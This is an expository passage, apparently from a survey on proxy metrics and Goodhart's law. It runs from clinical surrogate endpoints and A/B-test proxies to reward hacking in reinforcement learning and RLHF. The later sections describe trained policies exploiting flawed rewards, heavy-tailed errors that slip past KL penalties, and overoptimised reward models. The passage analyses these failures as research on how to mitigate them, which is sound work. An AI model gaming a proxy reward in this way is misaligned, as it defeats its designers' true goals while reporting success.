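The 0.014 depends on the simulation settings, so it can't be read as a 1.4% risk that the three-drug treatment is harmful. The researchers chose these settings themselves because a single earlier study does not show how much such curves vary between studies. The simulated deviations also average out to zero, whereas a toxic new drug would lower the whole curve for treated patients. Unless σ² is large, the simulations will seldom include a drop of that size.

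With data from many earlier trials, researchers can measure how much the relation between the surrogate and the outcome varies from trial to trial. They can then calculate the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real benefit. Hsiao and colleagues designed their method for cases with only one earlier trial.

### What no trial can observe about a patient

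Each patient in a trial receives either the treatment or the control, so nobody sees the same person's results under both. Suppose a trial has two equally common kinds of untreated patient, with (surrogate, outcome) values of (0, 1) and (3, 1), and two equally common kinds of treated patient, with values of (3, 0) and (2, 4). On average, treatment raises both the surrogate and the outcome by 1.

The trial would produce the same data in either of two cases. In the first, treatment would change the (0, 1) patients to (3, 0) and the (3, 1) patients to (2, 4), so patients whose surrogate rises get worse and those whose surrogate falls get better. In the second, it would change the (0, 1) patients to (2, 4) and the (3, 1) patients to (3, 0), so only the patients whose surrogate rises benefit.

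Most methods choose between such possibilities by assumption. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, plan for the worst one instead. Let Δ_S and Δ_Y be the changes that treatment would cause in one patient's surrogate and outcome. In its simplest form, the method predicts Δ_Y as β × Δ_S and scores the weight β by

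R(β) = E[Δ_Y²] − E[(Δ_Y − βΔ_S)²] = 2β E[Δ_S Δ_Y] − β² E[Δ_S²],

where E is the average over patients. The score is positive if using the surrogate gives better predictions than assuming that the treatment does nothing for anyone. Liu and colleagues choose the β whose score is highest under the least favourable pairing that they consider compatible with the data. In the example, E[Δ_S Δ_Y] is −3 under one pairing and +3 under the other, so every β except zero has a negative score under one of them. The method therefore sets β to zero, which means ignoring the surrogate. Recording patients' age and other characteristics narrows the possibilities, because part of the link between a person's two potential results comes from them.

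The framework also adjusts for a new population with a different mix of characteristics, assuming that patients with the same characteristics would have the same distribution of results in both populations. Hsiao and colleagues relax an assumption of this kind, so the two methods address different risks. A positive score also doesn't rule out the surrogate paradox for average effects, and Liu and colleagues give separate conditions for ruling it out.

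A test of the method used four trials in chronic kidney disease. The surrogate was the change in kidney function after 18 months, and the outcome was the change after two years. The test used each of three trials in turn to predict the effect of a very-low-protein diet in the fourth, where the actual estimate was 1.66 (standard error 0.72). The table gives standard errors in brackets. The last column assumes that a patient's results with and without treatment are independent.

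| Trial behind the prediction | Patients | Worst-case share of variation explained | Robust prediction | Prediction assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPA-CKD, a drug | 4,041 | 0.60 | 1.25 (0.72) | 1.46 (1.48) |
| MDRD-A, a diet | 584 | 0.28 | 2.34 (2.75) | 2.33 (9.20) |
| ALTITUDE, a drug | 8,150 | 0.00 | 0.00 (2.17) | 3.88 (8.42) |

The robust prediction from the largest trial was zero, which means that its data cannot justify relying on the surrogate. That prediction missed the benefit of a diet that probably did help, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious method can miss real effects. The example is also an easy one, because the surrogate is an early measurement of the outcome itself, yet two of the predictions have standard errors larger than the effect. The three trials behind the predictions tested other treatments, so it is doubtful that similar patients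 would have had similar results in them.

### Short-term metrics in online experiments

Companies that run websites can randomly show users one of two versions of a page and compare the results within days, but they usually want to know about something slower, such as whether customers will still be buying next year. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine many short-term measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome, in the hope that together they capture ways a change affects that outcome that any single measurement would miss.

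Let S now stand for the whole set of short-term measurements and X for people's characteristics before the experiment. The researchers first use historical records to estimate h(s, x), the expected long-term outcome of people with S = s and X = x. They then calculate h for everyone in the experiment and estimate the long-term effect as the difference in average h between the two groups.

The historical records don't have to include anyone who received the treatment, which makes the method practical for new products. But h must be the same in the records and the experiment, and S must meet Prentice's criterion among people with the same characteristics. In the direct-effect example, records of untreated patients would give h = 2s, and the index would predict a gain of 2 points from a treatment that lowers patients' outcomes by 1 point. Separate curves for each arm of an earlier trial of the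 drug would have included the direct harm.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of follow-up. Employment over the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than a direct estimate's. The index is more precise because it leaves out later ups and downs in employment unrelated to the training, but it also leaves out any late effect that the early quarters do not predict. Early employment is a favourable surrogate for later employment, as 18-month kidney function is for two-year kidney function.

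A company with a long record of experiments can check which short-term metrics moved in the same direction as the long-term one. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) treat each past experiment as one data point, so they compare the effects of changes instead of differences between users. But noise in the measured effects can create a false correlation. If an experiment happens to assign keener users to one version, both clicks and later purchases will look higher for that version. Suppose the true effects on two metrics are unrelated, the noise has four times the variance of the true effects, and the noise in the two metrics correlates at 0.8. The measured effects will then correlate at 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore estimate the noise and remove its contribution before choosing a proxy.

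They also found that the best proxy depends on the size of the new experiment. For a single metric, the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect is

r × √(v / (v + n)),

where r is the correlation between the true effects, v is the variance of the metric's true effects, and n is the variance of the noise. Take one metric with r = 0.8, v = 1 and n = 4, and a steadier one with r = 0.5, v = 1 and n = 0.5. The steadier metric is the better proxy, at 0.41 against 0.36. With ten times as many users the noise variance falls to a tenth, and the other metric is better, at 0.68 against 0.49. The researchers' method combines several metrics with weights chosen in this way, and on a large collection of experiments from a commercial recommendation system, the resulting proxies compared favourably with several simpler choices.

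These methods need different data, and a company or a regulator often has no choice about which data exist.

| Method | Data it needs | When not to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prentice's criterion | Surrogate and outcome in both arms of a trial | To judge a new treatment whose outcomes nobody has measured |
| Threshold of Yin and colleagues, in the form above | Surrogate and outcome on the old treatment, surrogate on the new one, and the size of the surrogate's effect on the outcome | The treatment may have a direct effect |
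| Surrogate threshold effect | Surrogate and outcome in several earlier trials | Only one earlier trial exists |
| Resilience measures of Hsiao and colleagues | Surrogate and outcome in one earlier trial, surrogate in both arms of the new one | Nobody can judge how much the relation might change |
| Robust measure of Liu and colleagues | Surrogate, outcome and patient characteristics in one trial, characteristics in the new population | The new population includes kinds of patient missing from the trial |
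| Surrogate index | Historical records of the surrogates and the outcome, and an experiment that measures the surrogates | The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that the surrogates miss |
| Proxy from past experiments | Short-term and long-term effects from many experiments | The new change is unlike the earlier ones |

### Better models at Booking.com

Developers of machine-learning systems rely on premise 4 when they improve a model's score on stored data and expect the product to improve too. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) checked this at the travel website Booking.com, which tests new models in randomised experiments on its customers. It compared how much each new model improved on its predecessor's score on stored data with how much it improved a business metric. The correlation was −0.1, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.45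 to 0.27.

The interval is wide enough to include a modest positive correlation, and the researchers warn against generalising from one company. The new models were also meant to improve on models that had already helped the business, so there may have been little left to gain. The offline score would probably have correlated much more strongly with the outcome in a comparison between good models and useless ones.

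At Booking.com, gains in the offline score went together with gains in the business metric only where the two metrics were almost the same. Some of the company's explanations for this resemble the routes to the surrogate paradox. A more accurate model can take longer to run, which affects customers directly but isn't measured by an accuracy score. When the company deliberately slowed its pages in an experiment, an increase of about 30% in waiting time reduced the share of visitors who booked by about 0.5%. A model trained to get clicks learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was already viewing. Customers clicked on them, presumably to compare, and then had so many similar options that fewer of them booked.

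## Picking the highest scores

Booking.com altered its models to raise their scores. Often, though, people use a metric only to choose among existing options. A city buys the driving program with the highest score, or a university admits the applicants who did best on a test. Choosing by score can still weaken or even reverse the relation between score and outcome. This is the simplest form of premise 5.

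Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a metric can break its relation to the goal:

- *Regressional*: choosing high scores also chooses large errors in the metric's favour.
- *Extremal*: very high scores occur in conditions where the usual relation no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the person using the metric intervenes, and the intervention breaks the relation.
- *Adversarial*: other people or systems with goals of their own break it.

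The causal variant occurs when premise 4 fails, and the adversarial variant depends on somebody reacting to the metric (premise 6). The first two variants can affect someone who picks from a fixed list, even if nobody intervenes or reacts.

### Scores that are partly luck

The simplest model of the regressional variant is

M = G + ξ,

where M is an option's score, G is its value by the intended goal, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. Measure all three from their averages, and suppose that G and ξ are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves). An option with score m then has an expected goal value of

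m × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(ξ)],

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the two variances are equal, this is m/2. A driving program that scores 10 points above average is really about 5 points better than average, which will disappoint a buyer who expected 10. But a program that scores 12 is about 6 points better, so the highest score is still the best choice. If all the programs are equally good, Var(G) is zero and the formula predicts no advantage at all, as with the city that bought the luckiest of a hundred.

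*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about AI systems that are part of the world they reason about, describes this as the easiest variant to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. When all the scores are equally noisy, the correction shrinks them in the same proportion, so the same option stays on top. When some scores are noisier than others, the correction can change the choice. Suppose program A scores 10 after one morning of tests, with an error variance equal to the goal variance, and program B scores 8 after four mornings, which cut the error variance to a quarter of that. The expected values are 10/2 = 5 for A and 8/1.25 = 6.4 for B, so the city should buy B.

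### Why the correlation shrinks among the best

With equal variances, score and goal correlate at 0.71 over all the options. The correlation falls to 0.38 among the top 10% by score and to 0.30 among the top 1%. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. The options on a shortlist have similar scores, but their errors still vary a lot, so the remaining differences in score are mostly luck.

The average goal value still rises as selection gets stricter, from 1.24 standard deviations above the mean for the top 10% of scores to 1.88 for the top 1% and 2.38 for the top 0.1%. A university may find that test scores hardly predict grades among the students it admitted, but this doesn't show that it would have admitted students with equally good grades if it had ignored the scores. To find that out, it would need to know what grades the applicants it rejected would have earned.

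*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when G and ξ are both normal, the correlation among the top scorers goes to zero as the selected share shrinks, but extremely slowly. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal, so that the correlation over all options is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²). El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection causes no serious trouble until the selected share is about as small as exp(−1/(2ε²)). For ρ = 0.99, that share is one option in 50 billion, and the correlation there is still about 0.7.

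### Thin and thick tails

These results change if very large errors are more common than under a bell curve. The *tail* of a distribution describes how fast the probability of extreme values falls. The table gives the average goal value of the selected options for three types of error. Goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of the goal and just large enough to make ρ 0.99. In the power-law case, the probability of an error larger than x falls as x^−2.5.

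| Options selected | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Top one in a million | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

An option can only score above 1 with a positive error, and a bad option needs a larger error than a good one. When errors are normally distributed, raising the cutoff score removes a larger proportion of the bad options, because extreme errors become rare very quickly. When errors are exponential, raising the cutoff removes the same proportion of both, so further selection doesn't increase the share of good options. When errors follow a power law, raising the cutoff removes a larger proportion of the good options. For example, suppose the cutoff rises from 1.5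 to 2. Of the options worth 1 that passed the old cutoff, only 18% pass the new one, because the error they need doubles from 0.5 to 1. Of the options worth 0 that passed the old cutoff, 49% pass the new one, because the error they need rises only from 1.5 to 2.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved the results for exponential and power-law errors. With exponential errors, the correlation among the top scorers is exactly zero beyond a certain cutoff. With power-law errors, it becomes negative, because bad options that score above the cutoff tend to exceed it by more. It later returns to zero as the top scorers' average goal value falls back to that of the whole list, at which point picking the top option in a million is hardly better than picking at random.

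Regressional error can therefore do real harm even when the relationship between score and goal doesn't change. A buyer who knew that the error followed this power law could still use Bayes' rule, which would lead them to pass over the highest scores and choose an option that scored about 1.

As a rule of thumb, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share than

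√(1/ρ² − 1).

This gives 14% for a correlation of 0.99 and about half for 0.9. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is very cautious. In the power-law column, the average goal value peaks at about 0.97 when the buyer takes the top 3% or 4%, and even the top 0.1% are much better than a random choice. At a correlation of 0.71, no selection is safe under the rule, yet in the example with equal normal variances every stricter cutoff improved the result. The rule is better read as a warning about thick-tailed errors than as a general limit.

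The tail of the goal matters as well. If exceptional options are more common than exceptional errors, they get most of the top scores, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between score and goal among those top scores approaches 1. If the goal and the error both have power-law tails and the error's is thicker, selection eventually does harm, but only when it is much stricter. In one of their examples ε is 1/256, and the harm begins when the buyer takes about one option in four million, instead of one in 256.

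Researchers use conflicting names for these results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation among the top scorers, and call Goodhart's law "weak" if that correlation is near zero and "strong" if it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look at the average goal value. They call the law "benign" if the goal still reaches its maximum while the correlation fades, "weak" if the goal stays below its maximum, and "strong" if it falls to its minimum. The power-law column is strong by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition and weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call the same result "catastrophic". Majka and El-Mhamdi's usage is more helpful to a buyer, who cares about what they end up with. By that usage, the normal error is benign and the other two are weak.

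### When worse options have larger errors

So far we have assumed that the error is independent of the goal, so good and bad options are equally likely to have their scores raised by luck. In practice, their chances often differ. A careful program may perform much the same every morning, while a reckless one is sometimes very fast and sometimes causes a jam.

Majka and El-Mhamdi did not assume that goal and error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the law remains benign whatever their correlation. They also constructed an example with a power-law error in which options with low goal values tend to have the largest errors. In that example the law is strong, and the average goal value falls towards zero, the lowest possible value.

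In this example, the average goal value falls faster as the bar rises if the error has a thinner tail. Suppose the bar is at 100, on a scale where the average goal value and the smallest possible error are both 1. If the probability of an error above x is x^−2, the options above the bar have an average goal value of about 0.0001. If it is x^−4, the average is 0.00000001. However, far fewer options clear the bar in the second case, so the comparison changes for a buyer who selects a fixed share of the options. Among the top one in 10,000, the average goal value is about 0.0001 with the thicker tail but about 4 with the thinner one, because the bar is then only about 11 and some options clear it mainly through their own high value. Among the top one in a million, the average is about 0.000001 with either tail. The thinner tail only delays the fall towards zero, which happens because large errors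 go with low values.

Even normal errors are unsafe if their size depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others have no error. The metric is right on average at every goal value, but nearly all the very high scores belong to options near the average. Those options are worth at most 1 above the average, so the average goal value of the options selected does not keep rising as the buyer raises the cutoff, as it would with independent normal errors.

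Developers of language models face this problem in *best-of-N sampling*, where a model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat it as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both kinds of score are normal, with means μ_c for right answers and μ_w for wrong ones, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, then accuracy improves at first and later declines towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

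N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

For example, suppose right answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives an N of about 7 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and about 3,000 if it is 1.25. Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it scores a right answer above a wrong one. The rate would be 71% in the first case and 73% in the second, so this test would hardly distinguish a reward model that fails after a handful of answers from one that works for thousands.

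Yano and colleagues also propose a way to estimate this N without knowing which answers are right. They fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assume that the curve with the higher mean represents the right answers. If a reward model scores wrong answers higher on average, that assumption is false and the estimate is unreliable.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for goals that can take any value within a range. If the errors are normally distributed and largest at one goal value, the highest-scoring of very many answers will tend to have that value. If that value is below average, best-of-N sampling eventually does worse than picking an answer at random.

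### Scores outside the observed range

The extremal variant can occur even when the relation between score and goal involves no luck. In one of the two versions that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, people use a simplified relation that is nearly right for the scores they have seen. Suppose that a driving program with an average speed of s km/h gets 2s − s²/80 per cent of commuters to work on time. A city tests programs at 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h and finds that 35%, 49%, 60% and 69% of commuters arrive on time. A straight line fits these results well, with a correlation of 0.995. But punctuality peaks at 80 km/h, and a program that averaged 110 km/h would do no better than the one at 50.

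In the other version, the relation holds exactly up to some point, and a different relation holds beyond it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the relation between its readings and storm damage changes at those speeds.

*Embedded Agency* compares the regressional and extremal variants to interpolation and extrapolation, respectively. Repeating the tests at 20 to 50 km/h would reduce the regressional error, but the city would learn little about 110 km/h. It can't work that out with Bayes' rule either unless it already has some idea of how the relation might change. The extremal variant is therefore harder to anticipate. To avoid it, a buyer has to test programs at the speeds in question or choose one whose score is high but not unprecedented.

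### A KL penalty does not exclude extreme rewards

Kwa and colleagues showed that the KL penalty in RLHF can fail to prevent such extremes when the reward error has a *heavy tail*, meaning a tail that falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose that under the base policy, the probability of an output with a reward above t is t^−3. A new policy behaves the same way, except that 1% of its outputs have rewards above 1,000. This raises the average reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If instead 0.001% of its outputs have rewards above 1,000,000, the average again rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. By going further into the tail, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount with almost no divergence. If the extreme rewards are errors, the new policy is no more useful than the base policy, since the two behave the same way nearly all the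 time.

This does not work if the rewards are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is 1, producing rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases would require a KL divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the goal and the error are independent, neither has a heavy tail, and the goal has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises the goal value without limit.

The theorem about heavy tails shows that useless policies with high rewards exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow during training. Developers can also prevent this failure by capping the reward, although a cap can distort the objective. For example, a stock-trading program's capped reward would not reflect the full size of huge gains or losses.

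Best-of-N sampling is less exposed because it chooses among only N outputs of the base policy, so it can't make very rare outputs common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the average reward grows no faster than a power of log N for a class of rewards that includes some heavy tails, but not power laws.

### What people can find out about the tails

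The correlation gives almost no information about the tail. All three errors in the table have a correlation of 0.99 and give the same results down to the top 10%, so they differ only at the extremes.

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words) with each of two open reward models. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of cases would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

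These results are reassuring, but they describe the reward, not its error, and nobody can calculate the error without knowing the goal. If errors were light-tailed and independent of the goal, optimising the reward should not lower true quality, but it did in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors are larger on outputs people would dislike, which would make this another case where the error depends on the goal.

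When answers are checkable, as in mathematics and programming, developers can measure the relation at the top directly. Gui and colleagues rank the answers to each question by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average goal value at rank u. The average goal value of best-of-N sampling is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

The factor N × u^(N−1) gives more weight to the top ranks as N grows. At N = 64, about half the chosen answers come from the top 1%. V can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere as the score rises, so developers can check whether the best-scoring answers are right less often than the ones scoring just below them.

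Gui and colleagues applied this test to public sets of 32 answers per question, covering five tasks and a range of reward models. Failures at the top were rare and occurred only in programming. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per question, no reward model showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When the researchers gave one model only the answers, its accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by N = 256.

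Tests at one level of selection can't guarantee the results of stricter selection. A problem that affects only the top 0.1% of scores can change the average result by at most 1% of the goal's range at N = 10, but by as much as 63% at N = 1,000. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the errors had a power-law tail that was very close to normal. The results were still improving at N = 512, although in theory they must eventually fall back to the average.

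Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down what people want from such a system, they argue, so nobody can know what the tail of the error looks like or tell in advance when further optimisation will do harm. They also think a thick tail is likely, because the system can go wrong in the many ways its objective leaves out. They suggest stopping training early or restricting the size of the model.

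Their paper builds on the theorems of El-Mhamdi and his co-authors without adding a new one. The paper is right that a high correlation is no guarantee, but a tail of unknown thickness is not necessarily thick, and the theorems cover only particular distributions. Developers who do not know where the breaking point is cannot tell whether a given limit lies before or after it. Someone choosing from a fixed list is in a better position, because they can measure the outcome for some of the top scorers before relying on the metric to choose among the rest.

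## Training a policy against an imperfect reward

A developer training a policy has no fixed list of options, so they can't test the top scorers first. Each round of training changes the policy slightly in whatever direction raises the reward, which takes it into situations the previous version rarely met. Training can therefore make premise 5 fail, because nobody has checked the proxy in those situations, which hardly ever came up when the designers chose it.

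### Where a policy spends its time

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps usually counting for less. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the weight shrinks at every step. Then

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × sum over t of γ^t × P(state s and action a at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. These shares are the frequencies used as coordinates in the argument about unhackable rewards. The reward formula stays fixed during training, so a policy can raise its score only by changing the shares.

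Small changes in behaviour can change the occupancy measure a great deal. Suppose a car can turn into a dead end that it can't leave. The base policy makes this mistake with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, and the new policy with probability 1 in 100. At any one step the two policies almost always do the same thing, and the KL divergence between their actions is only 0.036. But after 300 steps, 3% of the cars are stuck under the base policy and 95% under the new one.

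### Doing worse than the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues, who require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, say that *reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than that base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R),

where J(π, R) is the average true reward under π. The requirement of a correlation rules out rewards that were never reasonable. Training on the negative of the true reward would give terrible results, but few people would call that hacking a proxy. The base policy also provides a natural threshold, because a developer whose trained policy does worse would have been better off keeping the original.

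Under this definition, whether something counts as hacking depends on the base policy. If the true reward rises far above the base policy's level and then falls most of the way back, the definition does not count the drop as hacking. If the base policy acts at random, very little counts as hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on five simulated tasks. In a traffic simulator, the policy trained on average speed stopped the self-driving cars on the highway on-ramps. This let highway traffic flow freely and raised the average speed, but the cars on the ramps never arrived. In a pandemic simulator, the policy set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political downsides. In a third task, the policy gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The true reward measured the patient's health, while the proxy mainly rewarded saving money on insulin. In a language model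 task, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. In the last, a toy task, a robot watered tomatoes, and the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes look watered.

In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone produced a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

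The usual remedy in RLHF is to subtract a KL penalty that compares the two policies' actions. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing their occupancy measures instead, and using the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence*:

χ²(P‖Q) = sum over x of (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x).

The χ² divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If the base policy does something once in 1,000 steps and the new policy does it half the time, the KL divergence is 2.8 and the χ² divergence is 249. If the base policy does it once in a million steps, the KL divergence rises only to 6.2, but the χ² divergence rises to about 250,000.

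The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better). The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
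| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, two policies could give similar doses at each step and still produce very different glucose levels, so the penalty on actions did not help. The penalty on occupancy achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the occupancy penalty achieved only 11%, so a policy can avoid hacking and still be far from what the designers wanted. For the language model, the two penalties are the same because the task ends after the model gives one answer to one prompt. They would differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

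For each type of penalty, the researchers report results at the strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who cannot observe the true reward could not choose the strength this way, so these results show only what a well-chosen penalty can do. The researchers did not train the language model on its "true" reward because that reward also came from a model that could be hacked with enough optimisation.

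### What a correlation guarantees

A correlation under the base policy does guarantee something about other policies, provided they stay close to it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a formula. Let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and G its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

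G ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

where χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. With r = 0.9 and g = 1, a χ² of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.46. If the policy moved further to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 10, the formula guarantees only that the true reward has not dropped by more than 0.41.

The formula follows from the same split that explains why correlations do not chain. On the base policy's behaviour, with both rewards on a standard scale,

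true reward = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × U,

where U is the part of the true reward that the proxy misses. Now take the ratio of the new occupancy to the old one in each state and action. The variance of this ratio under the base policy is χ². Raising the proxy by g accounts for g² of the variance. The remaining χ² − g² comes from changes in behaviour that do nothing for the proxy, and in the worst case all of them lower U.

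The guaranteed true gain is above zero as long as χ² is below g²/(1 − r²). This limit is 5.3 in this example, but would be 1.3 with r = 0.5 and about 50 with r = 0.99. Beyond the limit, the true reward need not fall. If the extra changes in behaviour are unrelated to U, the true gain is r × g, or 0.9, whatever the value of χ². If they all raise U, the true gain is 2.2 when χ² is 10.

The formula also requires the new policy to take only actions that the base policy sometimes takes in the same state. If it takes any other action, χ² is infinite, and the true reward for that action could be anything without affecting r. For example, if simulated human drivers never park on an on-ramp, their behaviour gives no information about the true reward for parking there.

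Developers cannot calculate χ² exactly in a realistic task, so they train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the ratio from its output. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still visited states and actions that the base policy had not, partly because the second network had too little training. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. Their worst-case rewards leave out trajectories with states the base policy had not visited, for which no guarantee exists, but they report how common those states were.

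The formula can also serve as a training objective. In *max-min* training, the policy maximises its reward under the least favourable true reward that is compatible with r. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that this worst-case reward equals the right-hand side of the formula, apart from constants that don't affect which policy is best. In their tests, the max-min policy had the best worst-case reward, as expected from its objective, and its true reward remained competitive. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, they also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. The max-min policy had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of these correlations.

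Max-min training can be too cautious because some of the rewards it guards against are implausible. One variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown weights. This variant did better than plain max-min training when the worst-case reward was built from the features used in training, but its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on other features.

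### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition compares the policy before and after training. Karwowski and colleagues explain how the true reward can increase during training. In the space of occupancy measures, all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction in which the proxy increases fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one in which the true reward increases fastest, the true reward increases too.

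At some point the policy reaches a face and cannot move past it. Training then moves the policy along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward. That direction may lower the true reward.

For example, suppose the true reward is the distance north of the starting point, and the proxy is the distance north plus the distance east. The policy moves three units north and three east, so the true reward is 3 and the proxy is 6. There it meets a wall that runs two units east for every unit south. Following the wall for four units east and two units south raises the proxy to 8 but lowers the true reward to 1. If the wall had run north-east, both rewards would have kept rising.

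The policy gains less proxy reward per unit of distance each time it turns onto a new face, so it moves less and less in the proxy's own direction. The true reward is therefore more likely to fall later in training, though it never fell in about four in five of the researchers' 30,400 runs.

This geometry leads to a rule for stopping early. Let θ be the largest angle that the designers consider possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when

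proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × steepness of the proxy,

where the steepness is the gain per unit in the proxy's own direction. In the example the steepness is 1.41, so with θ = 45° the threshold is 1. The policy gains 1.41 per unit before it reaches the wall but only 0.45 along it. The rule therefore stops training at the wall, where the true reward is 3. If the designers knew that the angle was less than 18 degrees, the rule would let training continue, because any true reward that close to the proxy increases along this wall.

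The rule can also stop training too soon. If the true reward had been the distance east, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, following the wall would have raised it from 3 to 7. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

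They also derive their own max-min objective, which rewards movement in the proxy's direction and subtracts tan θ times the movement at right angles to it. Dividing Liu, Sun and Zheng's formula by r gives an expression of the same form, with r in place of cos θ. However, r describes only behaviour the base policy shows, while θ covers every possible policy.

### Overoptimised reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) contains the best-known measurements of this rise and fall in language models. Three OpenAI researchers examined how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model before its answers get worse. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models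 of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. The gold score, measured from its starting level, closely followed

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

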